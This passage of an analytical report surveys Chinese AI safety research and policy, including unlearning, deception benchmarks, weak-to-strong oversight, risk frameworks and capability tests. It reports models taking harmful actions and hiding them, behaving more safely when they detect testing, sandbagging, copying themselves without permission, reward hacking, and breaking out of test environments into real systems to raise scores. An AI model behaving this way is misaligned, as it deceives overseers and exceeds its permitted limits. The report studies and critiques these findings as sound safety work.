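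Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether forgetting is reversible and whether it damages other abilities. Developers want forgetting that is permanent and leaves other abilities intact. The team found one case that seemed to meet both conditions. In many others, either the knowledge came back or the model permanently lost other abilities too.

*Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, from Peking and Tsinghua universities, is one attempt to reach that goal. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the method removes information from the vectors that carry a model's internal activity by projecting them. The information can't be recovered from the projection alone, just as a solid object's depth can't be recovered from its shadow. The developers tested the method on school science subjects and on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where it outperformed the alternatives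 they tried. The mathematics guarantees only that the information is missing from the projected vectors. Other parts of the network may still hold it, so the claim that retraining cannot restore it needs a test like the one Xu and colleagues ran.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, assume that an attacker will succeed in changing the model, so they try to make the changed model useless. Their method, Self-Degraded Defense, from South China University of Technology, fine-tunes a model to answer harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee in reply to a question about killing someone. Malicious fine-tuning raises the probability of harmful answers by lowering the probability of the model's existing ones. Because those existing answers are well written, the attack should also damage the model's general ability, leaving it unable to follow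 instructions, including harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues report that the defence works against malicious fine-tuning and that models keep their abilities when users fine-tune them on harmless data. This is a clever answer to elasticity because it relies on lasting damage to the model rather than lasting refusals, but an attacker who can retrain a model may also be able to repair it. The defence is itself a small round of fine-tuning, which the theory of elasticity predicts will wear off.

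### Deception

Alignment can also fail to last if a model behaves well in training but badly in use. Xu, Li and colleagues' *Nuclear Deployed* (2025) tested 12 models that had already gone through their developers' training, using simulations in which being helpful, harmless and honest conflicted. Many of the models took harmful actions and then tried to hide them. Models with stronger reasoning were often riskier, which is evidence against the hope that reasoning alone makes models safer. The study cannot show what a model would do with real weapons, since a model may treat a simulated crisis as fiction, but it does show that a habit of refusing dangerous requests in conversation does not necessarily carry over when a model acts as an agent pursuing a goal.

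Researchers at Fudan University found that models can behave more safely when they recognise that someone is testing them, and that more capable models do so more often, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

Yang's group has tried to catch deception while a model is still reasoning. In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a chain of thought, then a comment on whether that reasoning is deceptive or unsafe, and then an answer. GPT-4o drafted the comments for the training data, and people corrected them.

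The team also built DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios covering flattery, strategic deception, evasion, pretending to be aligned and deliberate underperformance. They first ask a model for its view in neutral terms, then give it a goal that pressures it to depart from that view. The model counts as deceptive if its reasoning matches its original view but its answer does not.

Self-monitoring reduced the rate of deception from 37.4% to 20.6% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 27.2% to 15.6% in a Qwen model with 7 billion. The paper's headline figure of 43.8% is the average relative reduction. The baselines were ordinary versions of the models, prompted to reason step by step. A version of the same Llama model trained on R1's reasoning had a rate of 22.2%, so self-monitoring beat it by less than two percentage points, or about three scenarios. For Qwen, the advantage over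 the R1-trained version was more convincing, at nine points.

The measure would also count a model as honest if it kept its real intentions out of both its reasoning and its answer. The team studied this problem in a second experiment, rewarding a 12-billion-parameter model only for being helpful and telling it whether it was in evaluation or deployment. When a separate model penalised deceptive reasoning, such reasoning became rarer, but the gap between the model's behaviour in the two settings kept growing, apparently because it had learned to conceal its reasons. With self-monitoring, both deceptive reasoning and the gap stayed lower.

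The result is promising, but it comes from one model trained for 150 steps. The separate monitor had 72 billion parameters, so the experiment did not test whether a weaker supervisor can control a stronger model. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that self-monitoring assumes a model is already aligned well enough to judge itself, which is the main thing to establish when a model might be deceptive.

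### Supervising stronger models

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu proposed recursive self-critiquing, in which people judge critiques of answers they cannot check themselves. A person who cannot tell whether a long proof is correct may be able to judge a critique that points to one faulty step. The method is meant for superhuman AI, but the researchers could only test it with people, who did well, and with models from early 2025, which did not.

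Alibaba's debate method did use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weak model's judgments, and researchers measure how far it surpasses the weak one. Errors in those judgments limit the method, since the strong model may learn to copy them. In Alibaba's version, the weak model first learns from a debate between two strong models. Concordia AI reports that the weak model then gave better feedback, and that the method was particularly helpful when a group of small models acted as supervisors. The experiment is still only an analogy for people supervising superhuman AI. Debate helps when the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, which may no longer be true when both debaters are much more capable than the judge.

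Zeng Yi has argued for a broader goal than having weaker supervisors control stronger AI systems. *Redefining Superalignment*, a May 2025 paper that Concordia AI lists under the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, calls this goal human-AI co-alignment. People would keep the final say over important decisions, while AI systems would learn to infer what people need and consider their wellbeing without waiting for instructions. People and AI systems would adapt to each other as human values change. The paper proposes a framework and includes no experiment in which a weaker supervisor oversees a stronger model. The main difficulty with co-alignment is that a system able to infer what people want could use that ability to manipulate them, so people would still need an independent way to check its motives.

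### Looking inside the model

Interpretability might provide such a check, because it does not rely on what a model writes about itself. Safe-SAIL, from Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, uses sparse autoencoders. These small networks re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can see which texts activate a feature and label it with what those texts have in common, such as a particular kind of violence. Safe-SAIL produces a more detailed map of safety-related features, but this map does not by itself stop a model from giving a harmful answer.

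Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that in models that process images, certain attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input affect each other, respond to unsafe prompts before the model has written anything. A simple detector that monitors these heads cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%, according to Concordia AI, and left the model useful for normal prompts.

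X-Boundary, mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Lab, trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and safe content clearly apart. It reports better resistance to jailbreaks spread over several turns and fewer refusals of harmless requests. This may address the over-refusal that spoiled RealSafe-R1, since a model that doesn't clearly separate harmful from safe content has to refuse safe requests to catch similar dangerous ones.

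None of this work tested whether a weaker supervisor could oversee a stronger model. Someone has to decide which examples are harmful, which is difficult when supervisors can't judge the model's work. Anyone running a downloaded copy of a model could also leave out the Xi'an detector. X-Boundary's separation comes from training, so the further fine-tuning that weakens ordinary refusals might weaken it too.

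## Which risks should come first?

If further training can undo a model's alignment, developers need to decide which harms matter most before they release it. Chinese researchers and officials disagree about which to address first. Some want limits on frontier risk now, because it may be too late once a model has helped someone start a pandemic or escaped its operators' control. Others would start with harms that models already cause, such as leaked data and unlawful content, which are well documented and which developers have some idea how to address. Many people hold both views to some degree, and one state think tank argued for each within four months.

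### Setting limits in advance

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. According to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page, it divides frontier risk into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious people, loss of control from the model's own tendency to undermine human control, accidents from operators' errors or the model's misjudgments, and systemic risks from institutions that are badly matched to the technology.

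The framework turns the red and yellow lines of the AI-45° Law into a procedure. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could contribute to it. To find these scenarios, evaluators consider where a developer deploys the model, who or what might cause harm, and which capability would make the harm possible. For instance, a model that can find flaws in software is more dangerous when it has internet access and a criminal is giving it instructions.

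The lines create green, yellow and red zones. Developers can deploy a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control. This system resembles the policies of some American companies, and Yang and colleagues intended the yellow line to complement Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

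*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the procedure to 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers. The lab finished testing on July 10, 2025.

| Risk area | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into test servers and developing attacks without help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing another goal while developing AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
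| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and finding errors in laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
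| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, though the lab set the red lines itself and calls them preliminary. The result for biology and chemistry is inconclusive, and the lab says it would need more detailed threat modelling to go further. The lab also found that newer models' safety scores were gradually falling in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, contrary to the AI-45° Law.

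The persuasion result shows a practical problem with the zones. Most of the models fell in the yellow zone, which calls for controlled deployment, but developers had already given up that control over 13 of the 18 by releasing their weights. For open-weight models, the framework can work only if developers test them before release and are willing to withhold any that do badly.

Support for early limits extends beyond Shanghai AI Lab. At a July 2025 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Western scientists signed a statement calling for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. They said some existing systems already showed the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier statements had treated such risks as mostly in the future. Days later, at the World AI Conference's first safety plenary, Yu Xiaohui,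 who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, told the main forum that AI in charge of its own training might exceed human control. Chinese experts also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Yao was one of its senior advisers. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

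### Starting with present harms

China's binding rules have a different emphasis. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), they are mainly meant to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns.

Three national standards for generative AI, which were finalized in April 2025 and took effect in November, follow these priorities. The first lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to particular fields. Providers must address them when they filter training data, fine-tune a model, and monitor its prompts and outputs. The second standard gives more detail on filtering data. The third covers data labelling and requires fine-tuning on at least 200 examples per risk,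 or 6,200 in total if each example covers only one risk. Its final version requires 3% of labels to be safety-related, down from 30% in the draft.

The standards are officially recommendations, but Concordia AI explains that companies have to follow them in practice because they must submit keyword lists and test sets when they register their algorithms with regulators.

An early preparatory document for the first standard mentioned frontier risks, including deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological or chemical weapons. The drafters removed this passage before they published the draft standard, and the final version also omits it. The final standards therefore give companies little regulatory reason to test for such risks.

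CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, has given the clearest reasons for putting present harms first. Its November 2025 safety report ranks risks by how severe they are, how likely they are and how mature the technology behind them is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the resulting order:

- High priority goes to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems.
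- Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, because they are likely but less severe.
- Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is "medium-low". CAICT rates it as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology as immature.
- Low priority could go to risks from applications that are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

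This ranking is a reasonable way to decide what inspectors should check this year, but a weaker basis for planning research. Loss of control seems unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so scoring both likelihood and maturity comes close to counting the same fact twice. The ranking also leaves out how long a safeguard takes to develop. If reliable oversight of very capable models needs five years of research, waiting until the danger is likely means starting too late. CAICT partly accepts this point, since it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

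The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at all, even though it came out four months after Yu's warning in Shanghai. This omission is harder to explain, because CAICT's reasons for postponing work on loss of control do not apply here. AI can help with such weapons without being artificial general intelligence.

### Frontier risks in official guidance

TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, had already given these risks more attention in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025. The framework covers nearly 30 risks and warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also discusses the loss of human control over advanced systems and says that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Wang Yingchun,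 a Shanghai AI Lab researcher, called the new emphasis on keeping technology under human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025).

The proposed countermeasures are less impressive. The framework recommends leaving sensitive weapons-related data out of training, which may help but is difficult when the same facts appear in ordinary science. For loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. A company could build these into its own service but could not use them on a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. The framework recommends only that developers assess the spread of flaws from open-weight models more thoroughly, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

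Version 2.0 is also not binding. Under it, regulators in each sector should grade risks on five levels, based on a system's intelligence, its application and the scale of its use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The regulator has not rushed to issue new binding law on AI and keeps its influence partly by updating the framework each year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

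Guidance of this kind can still become compulsory. Four months after version 1.0 appeared, TC260 drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. But TC260's emergency response guidelines, also from September 2025, focus on harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks and do not mention loss of control, so in 2025 the instructions to companies did not yet reflect the change in official thinking.

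TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further on AI agents. It has a separate appendix on managing their risks, and it warns about models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities from evaluators. The framework is still not mandatory, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) notes.

### Tests of self-replication and cyberattack

The case for early limits is stronger if current models already show some of the behaviour people fear. In a 2025 study, Shanghai AI Lab gave 21 models practical reasons to copy themselves. In one scenario, a system came under heavy load and a copy could help the model monitor it; in the other, the model had fewer resources to run on. The lab divided self-replication into four steps: recognising that the situation called for action, deciding to replicate, making a working copy, and checking that the copy had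 achieved its purpose. Concordia AI reports that more than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

The same lab's July evaluation had placed most models in the green zone for self-replication. The scenarios may explain much of the difference, since the later study tested models in situations where copying would seem useful. Running extra copies of a program is also a normal response to heavy demand, so a model that does it without permission may be overzealous rather than trying to survive. Unauthorized copying is a good reason to restrict what agents can do on their own, but it is only weak evidence that a model could escape from operators who were trying to stop it.

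The two priorities overlap most in cyberattacks, which are both a present harm and a frontier risk. PACEbench, from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests whether a model can carry out an attack by itself under fairly realistic conditions. Earlier tests often told the model which machine was vulnerable. PACEbench uses networks of several machines without saying which are vulnerable, attacks that require a chain of steps, and real defensive software. Of the seven leading models tested, some succeeded against a single simple weakness, but their performance fell sharply on the larger networks, and none got past the defensive software. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

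That conclusion was outdated within a year. TC260's 2026 framework reports that models have since broken out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. This kind of change is part of the case for setting limits early, because a test covers only the models that exist when researchers run it.

CAICT's evaluation tested how much 15 open-weight coding models would help a person who wanted to cause harm. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. When people without expertise asked for attack code, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced jailbreaks and resisted 53.7% of malicious requests to rewrite existing code.

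These findings are compatible with PACEbench's, since a model may be unable to break into a well-defended network by itself and still save a human attacker a good deal of work. CAICT's results support its view that misuse of current models deserves attention now. They also suggest that present harms and frontier risks can't be neatly separated, since better coding models would make both kinds of attack easier.

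### Measuring risk over time

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track whether such risks are growing. It covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model receives a capability score from tests such as solving hacking challenges or correcting biology procedures, and a safety score from measures such as how often it refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks. The platform combines these scores into a Risk Index for each domain, in which high capability and low safety indicate high risk.

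According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* Platform, Concordia AI's summary of its first report, the highest index to date rose over the previous year by:

- 50% for loss of control
- 38% for biology
- 31% for cyber offence
- 17% for chemistry

These figures follow the riskiest model so far, so they can never fall, even if most new models become safer. The indices for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose early in the year and then declined in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while those for GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout. The index combines test scores and does not estimate the probability of harm, so a 50% increase does not mean that disaster became 50% more likely. The evidence for loss of control is especially indirect. One of the tests measures honesty, on the reasoning that a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or plans.

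The separate scores are more informative than the index. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, so their risk was higher. This fits the earlier results for R1. In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, yet on one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as proprietary ones, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. The biology gap matters more than the general similarity because developers cannot recall open weights.

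Biological misuse is probably the best argument against leaving frontier risks until later. It is much less speculative than loss of control, the relevant capabilities are already considerable, and many developers have not taken the fairly basic step of training their models to refuse harmful requests. Concordia AI's 2026 updates first found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and later that risk indices had risen severalfold, according to the headlines of its *AI Safety in China*.

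### What companies did

In July 2025, CAICT and its industry partners updated the voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies had endorsed in December 2024. Five more companies joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. The sixth commitment, which had been about research, was expanded to cover preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations. It did not define those risks, so a company could claim to have met the commitment without testing its models for biological weapons risks. CAICT also published 43 common practices for meeting the commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and not very informative about individual companies.

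Concordia AI's 2025 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, which covers the period up to June 2025, found that only three of 13 leading developers had published details of their safety assessments. DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 later, in September. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task as intended.

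DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing and Alibaba's Fu Hongyu helped write a 2025 article in *Science* that urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), neither company answered a 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk.

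As well as reporting on its own safety practices, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025. This is a family of open-weight guardrail models that other developers can use to classify a model's prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. The "controversial" label is for material whose harmfulness depends on the context, so a children's service could block it and a research service could allow it. This gives developers some control over the balance between safety and over-refusal without retraining the main model.

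One version of Qwen3Guard checks a complete prompt or answer. Another checks each token as the main model generates it, so a service can stop a dangerous answer partway through. This is especially useful for screening a reasoning model's chain of thought. But a guardrail model classifies text, so it is better suited to catching prohibited content than to stopping an agent that copies itself through a series of commands that may each look harmless on their own.
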